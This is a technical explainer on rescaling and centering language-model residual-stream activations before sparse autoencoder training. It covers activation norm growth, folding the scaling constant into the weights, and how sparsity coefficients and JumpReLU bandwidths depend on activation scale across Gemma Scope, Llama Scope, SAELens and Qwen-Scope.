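# Rescaling and centering language-model activations before sparse autoencoder training

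## Sparse autoencoders and the uneven size of residual-stream activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It reconstructs each activation vector from a few directions in a learned dictionary, which may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers want each direction to match something a person can recognize in the text. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs.

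Before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), practitioners often rescale and center the activations. Rescaling multiplies every activation by one constant so that the average size takes a standard value. Centering subtracts one fixed vector so that the data lie around zero. These steps can affect whether settings tuned on one layer still work on another, and how many of the SAE's units ever switch on.

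### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of n numbers for each token, called the activation. The width n is 768 in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,608 in Gemma 2 27B.

A transformer, the standard design for these models, builds its activations by addition. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector h:

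h′ = h + a + m

Here a is the attention output, m is the MLP output and h′ is the vector the next layer receives. The running vector is called the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures a layer's whole contribution by subtracting h from h′.

In most current models, the attention block and the MLP first normalize h, typically by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates, so doubling h leaves their input almost unchanged. But when an SAE trains on the raw h, the size of the vector directly affects the loss.

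The n coordinates can be hard to interpret individually because one coordinate may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept. To separate these combinations, they trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on a 512-neuron MLP layer.

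### The encoder, the decoder and two biases

Write x for an activation. The SAE's M hidden units are its latents, and M is usually much larger than n. The encoder turns x into a vector f of M latent activations, and the decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The encoder subtracts b from the input, multiplies the result by the matrix W, and adds the encoder bias c to give each latent's pre-activation. The function σ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. Each latent i has a direction in activation space, dᵢ, which is a column of the decoder matrix D. The decoder multiplies this direction by fᵢ and adds the result to the output. "Feature" refers both to the direction and to the concept it may represent.

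The decoder bias b is added to every reconstruction. The encoder above also subtracts b from its input, so b is a pre-encoder bias as well. Bricken and colleagues tie the two biases in this way and point out that this is equivalent to subtracting a fixed vector from all the data. Some SAEs omit the subtraction and compute f = σ(Wx + c).

### Three ways to enforce sparsity

Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.9. The oldest of the three methods takes σ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 0.9. That alone isn't very sparse, so the training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the latent activations (the L1 norm):

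loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The sparsity coefficient λ sets how heavily the loss weights sparsity against reconstruction accuracy. With this penalty, the columns of D need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing its output by halving every latent activation and doubling every column.

An L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. Suppose a token's activation, after subtracting the bias, is r times a unit vector. If a latent has that direction and activation f, the loss is (r − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = r − λ/2. With r = 3 and λ = 1, the best value is 2.5, so the SAE underestimates the signal even though the latent has the correct direction.

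TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f. With k = 1, the example becomes 3.0, 0, 0, 0. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly, but that number is the same for easy and hard tokens.

JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold θ. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. With every θ at 0.5, the example gives 3.0, 0, 0, 0.9. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, pair this function with a penalty on the number of active latents:

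loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

In the one-direction case, switching the latent on now adds λ to the loss however large its activation is, and leaving it off adds r². The latent should therefore fire at its full value r when r² exceeds λ. But the number of active latents changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient with respect to θ. Lieberum and colleagues instead use an estimated gradient with an additional setting, the bandwidth ε, which controls how close to the threshold a pre-activation must be to influence the estimate.

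### L0, FVU and dead latents

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It describes any SAE, whether or not the loss contains an L0 penalty.

For accuracy, a common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. Worse scores are possible, since an SAE that gets the mean wrong can do worse than a constant guess. The measure has no units: multiplying all the activations and reconstructions by ten leaves it where it was. It does weight directions by how much the data vary along them, so a low FVU can coexist with poor reconstruction of everything outside a few dominant directions.

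A dead latent never activates on a large sample of inputs. The sample must be large because a latent for a rare concept may fire only once in ten million tokens and look dead on a hundred thousand. A dead latent usually stays dead, because the reconstruction loss sends no gradient to its encoder weights while its output is zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can be dead. Its pre-activation may be negative on every input, or, in a TopK SAE, it may be positive but never among the k largest. If 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, only about 9,600 latents can contribute to the reconstruction.

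Bricken and colleagues found that some of their latents stopped firing during training, so they periodically reset those latents' encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

### Why norms grow with depth

The size of an activation is its norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Suppose a layer adds a vector u to the residual stream. Then

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·u + ‖u‖²

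If u has no particular relation to h, the middle term averages to zero and the squared norm grows by ‖u‖². *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which L independent contributions of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √L. The norm grows faster when updates point partly along the existing stream, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes. The norm falls only if u points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last.

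The best-known early measurements are in a blog post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), by StefanHex and TurnTrout. In GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, they found that the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. That compounds to a factor of nearly 5, whereas the √L rule predicts about 2.9, so the layers must do more than add unrelated vectors of constant length. The attention weights grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which suggests that training had built at least part of the growth into the weights.

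Their favored explanation is based on normalization. To erase an old component of h, a layer has to write its exact negative, but the layer receives only a normalized copy, which makes the component's original size hard to recover. It is simpler to write new information at a slightly larger scale than the old. This is a guess about why training produces such weights, and it doesn't fit all their measurements. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm decreased across some layers.

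More recent models show the same tendency, at very different rates. For Gemma 2 27B, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives average norms of roughly 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last of the 46 layers. The overall increase is 46-fold, despite one large drop from 29,200 at layer 42 to 25,100 at layer 43. The averages cover story text from the 50th token onward, so they exclude the atypical first token of each sequence.

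Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared three models at five layers each, starting at layer 4 and ending before the final layer. Across these layers, the mean activation norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia 6.9B and 8.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. More strikingly, norms in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama at matched depths.

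Width can't account for that gap, since all three models have n = 4,096. Between models of different widths, it can also change the norm. If the typical coordinate has the same size in both models, the norm grows with √n, so it would be about 2.4 times as large in Gemma 2 27B as in GPT-2 small. Any difference beyond that must come from architecture and training. Kumar and colleagues read the activations only at the final equals sign of arithmetic prompts, so the exact ratios may not hold for ordinary text.

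*Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) found that the norm of residual-stream activations grew 4.3-fold across the analyzed layers of GPT-2 small, 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. These increases are smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" reported in *LayerRoPE* (2026), which measures from the input embeddings, the vectors that exist before any layer has run. Lieberum and colleagues also report multiple orders of magnitude, in a comparison that includes the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs as well as the residual stream. A layer's norm is worth measuring when training an SAE because neither depth nor width predicts it well.

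### Scale, offset and extreme tokens

A large average norm can have different causes. The simplest is overall scale, where every activation is large regardless of its direction.

Activations can also have a constant offset, meaning that they share a large mean and differ from one another only slightly. Simon and colleagues trace the offset to a handful of coordinates that take large, nearly constant values on every token. They found this pattern in the protein models ESM3 and AlphaFold3, whereas no coordinate dominates in GPT-2. They measure the offset's severity with the offset ratio γ, which is the norm of the mean divided by the norm of the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations.

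Some individual tokens also have extreme norms. Many models automatically place a start marker at the beginning of the text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, the norm at that position jumps from about 20 after the first layer to 594 at layer 5, then hardly changes through layer 20. The paper puts the norm at around 14 times that of typical later tokens and gives a similar ratio for Mistral-7B. The marker's vector was identical across all eight test prompts because no earlier tokens can affect it.

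The size of the effect varies by model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the first-position norm ratio peaks at 309.7 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 3.4 in Qwen 3.5-9B. The very large norms come from massive activations, which are very large values, usually in a few coordinates, that can distort SAE training. Norms also vary among ordinary tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found much more variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen at most layers, and suspect that Gemma's extra normalization steps are the cause.

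An invented example with n = 2 and four tokens shows how the three properties differ. Variance here means the average squared distance from the mean, which is the denominator of FVU.

| Dataset | The four activations | Mean | Average norm | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Larger scale | (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10), (0, −10) | (0, 0) | 10 | 100 |
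| Constant offset | (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1), (10, −1) | (10, 0) | about 10 | 1 |
| One extreme token | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −37) | (0, −9) | 10 | 262 |

The last three datasets have nearly the same average norm, but dividing by 10 restores the baseline only for the first of them. In the offset dataset, division leaves four vectors close to (1, 0) that differ by a tenth or two, whereas subtracting the mean restores the baseline. Neither operation restores the baseline for the dataset with the extreme token. Division shrinks its three ordinary activations to a length of 0.1, and subtracting the mean moves them to (1, 9), (−1, 9) and (0, 10), which gives them a large shared offset.

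## Rescaling a dataset by one constant

Rescaling multiplies every activation vector in a dataset by the same positive constant s. This preserves the angles between vectors and the ratios of their norms, whereas normalizing each token separately would erase the differences in norm. Because norms differ so much between layers, each layer gets its own constant. Practitioners estimate it from a sample, train the SAE on the rescaled activations, and then usually adjust the trained parameters so that the SAE works on raw activations.

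### Estimating the constant

The first step is to run the language model on some text, collect the activations at the chosen layer and average their norms. The constant s is the target norm divided by that average. If the average norm is 96 and the target is 48, s is 0.5.

An older version of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, estimates the average norm over 1,000 batches by default, or about 4.1 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per batch. OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data.config* describes a similar option in a library for vision models, with dataset statistics computed from 524,288 random samples. Both samples are ample. If the standard deviation of the norms is 30% of their mean, 10,000 independent tokens give the average with a standard error of about 0.3%. Tokens from the same document are correlated, which is a reason to sample more.

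The choice of tokens for the sample matters more. They should be the ones the SAE will train on, because a few start tokens with enormous norms can shift the estimate. Lieberum and colleagues leave out start, end and padding tokens altogether for Gemma Scope.

### Folding the constant into the weights

Write x for a raw activation. During training the SAE receives sx, and dividing its output by s gives a reconstruction of x:

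f = σ(W(sx − b) + c)

x̂ = (Df + b)/s

Folding removes both the multiplication and the division. Start with the pre-activation z and take out a factor of s:

z = sWx − Wb + c = s(Wx + (c − Wb)/s)

The expression in the outer brackets is z/s. It is the pre-activation of an SAE that takes x directly, with the old encoder weights and a new encoder bias. What remains is to check that σ treats z/s as it treated z. Dividing by a positive number changes neither the sign of a pre-activation nor the ranking of the latents, so ReLU and TopK leave the same latents active. For JumpReLU, z exceeds the threshold θ exactly when z/s exceeds θ/s, so the threshold has to shrink or grow with everything else. In all three cases the new latent activations are f′ = f/s, and the reconstruction becomes

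x̂ = (Df + b)/s = Df′ + b/s

The folded SAE therefore has these parameters:

- Encoder weights: W′ = W
- Decoder weights: D′ = D
- Encoder bias: c′ = (c − Wb)/s
- Decoder bias: b′ = b/s
- JumpReLU thresholds: θ′ = θ/s

Lieberum and colleagues give the same formulas with C = 1/s. The formulas include Wb because they also absorb the pre-encoder bias, so their released encoder subtracts nothing from its input. An SAE that keeps the subtraction uses c′ = c/s and subtracts b′ instead of b. If the code stores the logarithm of each threshold, folding subtracts ln s from the stored value.

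A second way to fold keeps the latent activations at their training values. It sets W′ = sW, c′ = c − Wb and D′ = D/s, with b′ = b/s as before and the thresholds unchanged. The reconstructions are identical, but a decoder column that had length 1 now has length 1/s. The first version is more convenient for editing activations, because in that version fᵢ is the length, in the model's units, of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction.

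Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, need one more factor because the input and output can have very different norms. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a suite of 256 SAEs and transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, uses one constant for the input and another for the output. Since the latent activations are on the input's scale, folding multiplies D by s_in/s_out, divides the decoder bias by s_out and divides the encoder bias by s_in. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the extra factor by dividing both input and target by √n, because the MLP's normalization step already gives every input that norm.

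Some teams also fold in the lengths of the decoder columns. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal research notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, the columns have no fixed length during training, and the sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its column. After training, the team divides each column by its length and multiplies the matching encoder row and bias by that length. *Circuits Updates* (2025) repeats these formulas for JumpReLU SAEs but omits the threshold, which must also be multiplied by the column's length.

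Conversely, for every SAE on raw activations there is one on rescaled activations with the same active latents and the same FVU, so rescaling can't make a dataset easier to reconstruct in principle. Rescaling still matters because the sparsity coefficient, bandwidth, initial thresholds and learning rate are plain numbers whose effects can depend on how large the activations are.

### Average norm √n or mean squared norm 1

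Anthropic's notes of April 2024 and January 2025 set s so that the average norm equals √n, as does Llama Scope. Lieberum and colleagues set the mean of the squared norms to 1 in Gemma Scope.

The targets imply different coordinate sizes. A vector of norm √n has coordinates with a root mean square of 1, whatever its width n. With a norm of 1, the root mean square is 1/√n, which is about 0.021 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.016 in Llama 3.1 8B.

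Anthropic and Lieberum and colleagues give similar reasons for rescaling. Anthropic wants a given λ to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. Lieberum and colleagues want λ and the bandwidth ε to carry over between layers, and between sites within a layer, such as the attention output and the residual stream. They point out that without rescaling, differences in norm would change the scale of the reconstruction loss but not that of the sparsity penalty. They call their method similar in spirit to Anthropic's. Neither team reports an experiment comparing the two targets, and the folding argument gives little reason to expect a difference once every setting has been converted.

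A subtler difference is the statistic itself. The mean squared norm equals the square of the average norm plus the variance of the norms:

mean of ‖x‖² = (mean of ‖x‖)² + variance of ‖x‖

The root-mean-square norm is therefore always at least as large as the average norm, and the gap widens as norms become more uneven. If the norms have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, the two differ by only 2%. But if one token in every 1,024 has 310 times the norm of the rest, roughly the peak first-position ratio in Llama 3.1 8B, it raises the average norm by 30% and the root-mean-square norm almost tenfold. The ordinary tokens would then end up at 77% of the intended size under the √n convention and about 10% under the Gemma Scope convention. Excluding special tokens before estimating the constant is much more important for a mean-square target.

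### A worked example at n = 2,304

Gemma 2 2B has n = 2,304, so √n = 48. In a hypothetical layer where the norms have a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 28, the mean squared norm is 96² + 28² = 10,000, and its square root is 100. The √n convention gives s = 48/96 = 0.5, and the unit-mean-square convention gives s = 1/100 = 0.01.

Dividing by 0.5/0.01 = 50 converts a bias, threshold or latent activation from the first convention to the second. The factor differs from 48 because one convention uses the average norm and the other uses the root-mean-square norm. The table shows one latent on one token, where w is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. The raw column gives the values after folding, with w·b still separate from the encoder bias.

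| Quantity | Raw | Average norm √n | Mean squared norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling constant s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Average norm | 96 | 48 | 0.96 |
| Root-mean-square coordinate | 2.08 | 1.04 | 0.021 |
| Encoder row times activation, w·x | 30 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Encoder row times decoder bias, w·b | 8 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Encoder bias c | −2 | −1 | −0.02 |
| Pre-activation, w·x − w·b + c | 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
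| Threshold θ | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

The pre-activation is twice the threshold in every column, so the latent fires in all three versions. In the raw column, absorbing the pre-encoder bias combines w·b and c into a single encoder bias of −10. The folding formula gives the same value from either convention, since (−1 − 4)/0.5 = −10 and (−0.02 − 0.08)/0.01 = −10.

The same conversion helps when comparing published settings. Lieberum and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001. In SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a configuration modeled on Anthropic's starts them at 0.1, with activations at the √n scale. On this layer, 0.001 converts to 0.05 at that scale, so the second threshold is twice the first, although the published numbers differ by a factor of a hundred. The conversions for λ and ε are different.

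### Using an SAE without its constant

Suppose someone downloads the unfolded √n version and feeds it raw activations. The input term is now 30 instead of 15, but the biases keep their training values, so the pre-activation is 30 − 4 − 1 = 25. The correct value in raw units is 20, so the latent's contribution is 25% too large. On a weaker token with w·x = 16, the latent should be off, because the folded pre-activation is 16 − 10 = 6, below the threshold of 10. Without the constant, the pre-activation is 16 − 5 = 11, above the threshold of 5, so the latent fires.

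Those errors are modest because s is close to 1. With the unit-mean-square version, the input is 100 times too large, so the biases and threshold have little effect. The latent fires whenever w·x exceeds 0.2, when the correct cutoff is 20. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, all with these biases and thresholds, and its encoder rows are random unit vectors. For an activation of norm 100, the products w·x would have a standard deviation of 100/48, or about 2.1. Roughly 46% of them would exceed 0.2, so some 7,600 latents would fire on a single token. At the correct cutoff, practically none would. Trained encoder rows aren't random, but an L0 in the thousands is a reasonable sign of this error to look for.

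When s is greater than 1, omitting the constant can instead keep latents from activating when they should. If the average raw norm were 12, the √n convention would use s = 4. A raw w·x of 3.75 should be scaled to 15, giving a pre-activation of 10. Without the constant, the pre-activation is 3.75 − 5 = −1.25, and the latent does not activate. A user could easily conclude that much of the dictionary was dead.

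The problem can be harder to notice in TopK SAEs, because exactly k latents pass the selection at any scale. The wrong balance between inputs and biases can still change which latents are selected and how strongly they fire. An SAE without biases or thresholds would not have this problem, because doubling its input would double its latent activations and its output.

The opposite mistake is to rescale twice. If a user multiplies the activations by 0.5 before passing them to the folded SAE, the pre-activation in the example falls from 20 to 15 − 10 = 5. This is below the threshold of 10, so a latent that should be on is off.

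Researchers often test an SAE by replacing the original activation in the language model with the SAE's reconstruction. With the unfolded unit-mean-square version, forgetting to divide the reconstruction by s leaves the residual stream 100 times too small. The next block's normalization corrects most of the shrinkage in that block's input, but the block then adds its output to the residual stream at the usual size, where it far outweighs everything the earlier layers wrote.

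### What released SAEs and libraries do

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, follows the same convention as Google DeepMind's earlier release. It rescales activations to a mean squared norm of 1 for training, then folds the constant into the trained autoencoders, so both releases take raw activations as input.

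Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders, which use one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues normalize each of these layers separately, which they say makes training more stable, especially when they start from the weights of single-layer SAEs. In Gemma 2 27B, from the previous generation, the average norm at layer 31 is nearly six times that at layer 12, so with a shared constant, errors of the same relative size would count about 35 times as much at layer 31. With separate constants, the transcoder formula applies again, because a latent may take its input at one layer's scale and contribute to the reconstruction of another.

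In Llama Scope, He and colleagues write that they normalize the input to a norm of √n, which could mean every token, but their formula divides √n by the expected norm, which gives a single constant for the dataset. They fold this constant into the released weights. Their software has since gained other options, and its documentation, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, lists normalization by token, by batch and by dataset, with dataset as the default. A conversion function folds the dataset constant into the weights and biases and switches the SAE to an "inference" mode that applies no normalization.

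SAELens lets whoever trains the SAE choose whether to rescale activations. Its `normalize_activations="expected_average_only_in"` setting multiplies them by √n divided by their average norm, according to the older source code. The developers recommend this setting for reproducing Anthropic's JumpReLU setup and also use it in their example of Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU loss. Settings copied from the DeepMind example therefore apply to activations at the √n scale, although DeepMind's own SAEs train at unit mean square. The short TopK and BatchTopK examples don't include the setting, so two SAEs from the same library may have trained at different scales. The training configuration stored with each SAE should show whether the setting was used.

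The older SAELens code also resets the constant to 1 whenever it creates the object that supplies activations, and it doesn't save the estimate. According to a later changelog entry, reproduced by Safety CLI, the code was changed to save the constant in training checkpoints and remove it once it is folded into the SAE's weights. An intermediate checkpoint and a finished SAE from the same run may therefore need differently scaled inputs.

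Whether the Qwen SAEs were trained on rescaled activations is less certain. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) released TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The training description covers an extra loss against dead latents and a filter for activations with extreme norms, but doesn't mention a rescaling constant. The example code in the model card *SAE Res Qwen3.5 27B W80K L0 50* multiplies the raw residual stream by the encoder weights and adds the encoder bias, with no scaling step. For another model in the suite, Qwen describes each checkpoint as a dictionary of just four tensors. This is all consistent with training on raw activations, but equally consistent with training on rescaled ones and folding in the constant afterward, since the first folding method leaves both weight matrices unchanged. Users can pass in raw activations either way, but anyone reproducing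 the training run would need to know which it was.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which is from a different developer than the similarly named Qwen-Scope, contains SAEs trained on programming text for all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Unlike the official Qwen-Scope files, each checkpoint stores its own input scale, √n divided by the average norm. A script written for the official files could load one of these encoders and run without an error while skipping the scale. Accidentally using a neighboring layer's scale would be even harder to notice.

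A folded constant still depends on the activations used to estimate it. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether this matters for an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and applied to activations from the instruction-tuned version. They rescaled the new activations to match the base model's expected norm. This lowered L0 but made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction very slightly worse, so they found no benefit in recomputing the constant.

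## How rescaling carries sparsity settings across layers and models

The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty in an SAE's loss scale differently with the size of the activations, so a penalty weight λ that works well on one layer can be far too weak or too strong on another. Rescaling each layer's activations to a common size removes this source of mismatch. The algebra behind rescaling also gives the λ that each layer would need without it.

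### How λ depends on scale

If every activation in a dataset is multiplied by s, folding in reverse turns any SAE for the original data into one for the rescaled data. Each token activates the same latents in both SAEs, but the new SAE's latent activations and reconstruction errors are s times as large.

Let E be the original SAE's average squared error and A the average L1 norm of its latent activations. If the new coefficient is λ′, the counterpart's loss is

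s²E + λ′sA = s²(E + (λ′/s)A)

The s² in front multiplies every SAE's loss equally, so it doesn't change which one is best. The bracketed expression is the original loss with λ′/s in place of λ, so λ must grow in proportion to s to keep the same solution.

An L0 penalty counts active latents, and the count doesn't change with scale:

s²E + λ′L0 = s²(E + (λ′/s²)L0)

With an L0 penalty, λ must grow as s². In Gemma 2 27B, the average norm rises 46-fold from the first layer to the last, so an L1 coefficient carried over from the first layer would have to be 46 times as large on the last, and an L0 coefficient about 2,100 times as large.

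For a TopK SAE, k can stay the same when the data is rescaled, because the latents rank the same at any scale and there is no sparsity penalty to balance against the error. If the loss includes an extra squared-error term to revive dead latents, its coefficient also stays the same, because that term and the main error both grow by a factor of s². Rescaling can't make the same k mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes, although Stevens recommends an average norm of √n for that purpose in *Training SAEs*. There may be other reasons to rescale data for a TopK SAE, such as the learning rate.

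A small example shows how poorly a λ copied from one layer can suit another. Suppose one token's activation, after subtracting the decoder bias, has components of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 along three orthogonal latent directions. A deeper layer has the same structure, but its components are ten times as large. The table gives the latent activations that minimize the loss, based on the results for a single direction. An L1 penalty subtracts λ/2, and an L0 penalty switches off any latent whose squared activation is below λ.

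| Setting | Smaller layer: 3, 1.2, 0.4 | Larger layer: 30, 12, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0 | 29.5, 11.5, 3.5 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 25, 7, 0 |
| L0 penalty, λ = 1 | 3, 1.2, 0 | 30, 12, 4 |
| L0 penalty, λ = 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 30, 12, 4 |
| L0 penalty, λ = 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 30, 12, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3, 1.2, 0 | 30, 12, 0 |

With a sparsity coefficient of λ = 1, the layer with larger activations gets a denser solution under either penalty. To match the other layer's solution, it needs λ = 10 with the L1 penalty or λ = 100 with L0. Using either value on the layer with smaller activations turns off all of its latents. If we first rescale both layers' activations to the same average norm, the same λ gives matching solutions.

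### Summed and averaged losses

Published values of λ also depend on whether the code sums or averages the squared error over the n coordinates. The losses above sum it, but many implementations average it. The loss is then E/n + λA, which is minimized by the same parameters as E + nλA. A λ used with an averaged error is therefore equivalent to one n times as large with a summed error, and the same factor applies to an L0 penalty.

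Some implementations average the sparsity penalty as well as the squared error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a mean squared error and the mean absolute latent activation, with 768 coordinates, 8,192 latents and λ = 0.01. In a loss that sums both terms, the equivalent coefficient is 0.01 × 768/8,192, or about 0.0009. If the code had averaged only the error, the equivalent coefficient would have been 7.68. Copying λ = 0.01 into a codebase that averages differently could therefore change the effective penalty by a factor of several thousand, even if the activations have the same scale.

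### What each convention keeps constant across widths

Within one model's residual stream, the width n is the same at every layer, so setting the average norm to √n works about as well as setting the mean squared norm to 1 for carrying λ from layer to layer. Between models of different widths, the two conventions keep different quantities constant. The comparison below is derived from the loss functions for orthogonal latents, not from experiments.

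An L1 penalty with λ = 5 subtracts 2.5 from every active latent. If the average norm is √n, where n is the model's width, a typical coordinate has a size near 1 at any width, and so does the activation's component along a randomly chosen direction. The subtraction is therefore 2.5 times the size of a typical coordinate at any width, but it is a smaller fraction of the whole vector's length in a wider model because the vector is longer.

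| L1 penalty | n = 768 | n = 4,608 |
|---|---|---|
| Average norm √n, λ = 5: subtraction relative to a typical coordinate | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average norm √n, λ = 5: subtraction relative to the average norm | 9.0% | 3.7% |
| Average norm 1, λ = 0.18: subtraction relative to a typical coordinate | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| Average norm 1, λ = 0.18: subtraction relative to the average norm | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Under an L0 penalty, activating a latent reduces the total loss when its squared activation exceeds λ. If the mean squared norm is 1, λ is this threshold as a fraction of the mean squared norm. Lieberum and colleagues report an L0 of about 50 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with λ = 0.0006, for dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents. In the orthogonal case, each active latent would have to account for at least 0.06% of the mean squared norm, and that percentage would be the same in a model of any width. Under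 the √n convention, the mean squared norm is roughly n, so a fixed λ corresponds to a fraction of λ/n, which falls as models get wider.

The right convention depends on how the number of active features per token grows with model width. The √n convention keeps each feature's length the same if that number grows in proportion to width, and the unit-mean-square convention does so if the number stays fixed. The actual growth could easily fall between these two cases, and then neither convention would carry λ perfectly from a small model to a large one.

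### Bandwidth, thresholds and the tanh penalty

λ isn't the only setting with units. JumpReLU SAEs also have the bandwidth ε, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced together with the method for training the thresholds. They start from the gradient of the expected loss with respect to one latent's threshold:

(average of I at z = θ, minus λ) × p(θ)

Here z is the latent's pre-activation, and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. I equals 2θ times the component of the reconstruction error along the latent's direction, and it measures how much worse the reconstruction gets when the latent switches off. The formula treats a latent exactly at its threshold as half on. In the orthogonal case, this leaves an error of θ/2 along that direction, so I = θ². The gradient is then zero when θ = √λ, which agrees with the rule that a latent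 should fire when its squared activation exceeds λ. With λ = 0.0006, the threshold would settle near 0.024.

No pre-activation in a finite batch falls exactly on θ, so the method uses those within ε/2 of it. The window's width, ε, is in the same units as the pre-activations, so it must grow in proportion to s. After a sweep, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose ε = 0.001 for data with a mean squared norm of 1, and Lieberum and colleagues kept that value throughout Gemma Scope.

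Rescaling the data without adjusting ε can leave almost no activations inside the window. For example, with n = 2,304, ε = 0.001, a threshold of 0.024 and a random unit vector as the encoder row, about 39 activations in a batch of 4,096 fall inside the window if the pre-activations follow a normal distribution. Rescaling the data to an average norm of √n and converting the threshold, but leaving ε at 0.001, reduces that to fewer than one per batch. Lieberum and colleagues describe how too small a bandwidth makes the gradient estimates so noisy that the thresholds fail to train, and the SAE isn't sparse. Too large a bandwidth gives steadier but biased estimates, with good sparsity and worse reconstruction.

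Anthropic's 2025 recipe uses ε = 2, which is 2,000 times Gemma Scope's value, mostly because the units differ. In the worked example at n = 2,304, dividing by 50 converts lengths from the √n convention to unit mean square, so ε = 2 becomes 0.04, still 40 times Gemma Scope's value. Anthropic starts the logarithm of each threshold at 0.1, so the threshold itself starts at about 1.1. The window around it then runs from about 0.1, which is close to zero, to 2.1.

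The two recipes also differ in which parameters receive gradients. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' method, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, and the reconstruction loss alone trains the other parameters. Anthropic lets the gradient through the estimator reach all the parameters. A bandwidth that works in one recipe may therefore be wrong in the other, even after conversion.

Anthropic's recipe replaces the L0 count with a smooth penalty:

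λ_S × sum of tanh(c × fᵢ × ‖dᵢ‖), with c = 4

The product fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Because tanh rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1, the penalty behaves like an L1 penalty with coefficient 4λ_S for very short contributions and like a constant λ_S per latent for long ones. The transition occurs at a length of about 1/c = 0.25. For a contribution of length 1, the size of a typical coordinate under the √n convention, the penalty is already 99.9% of λ_S.

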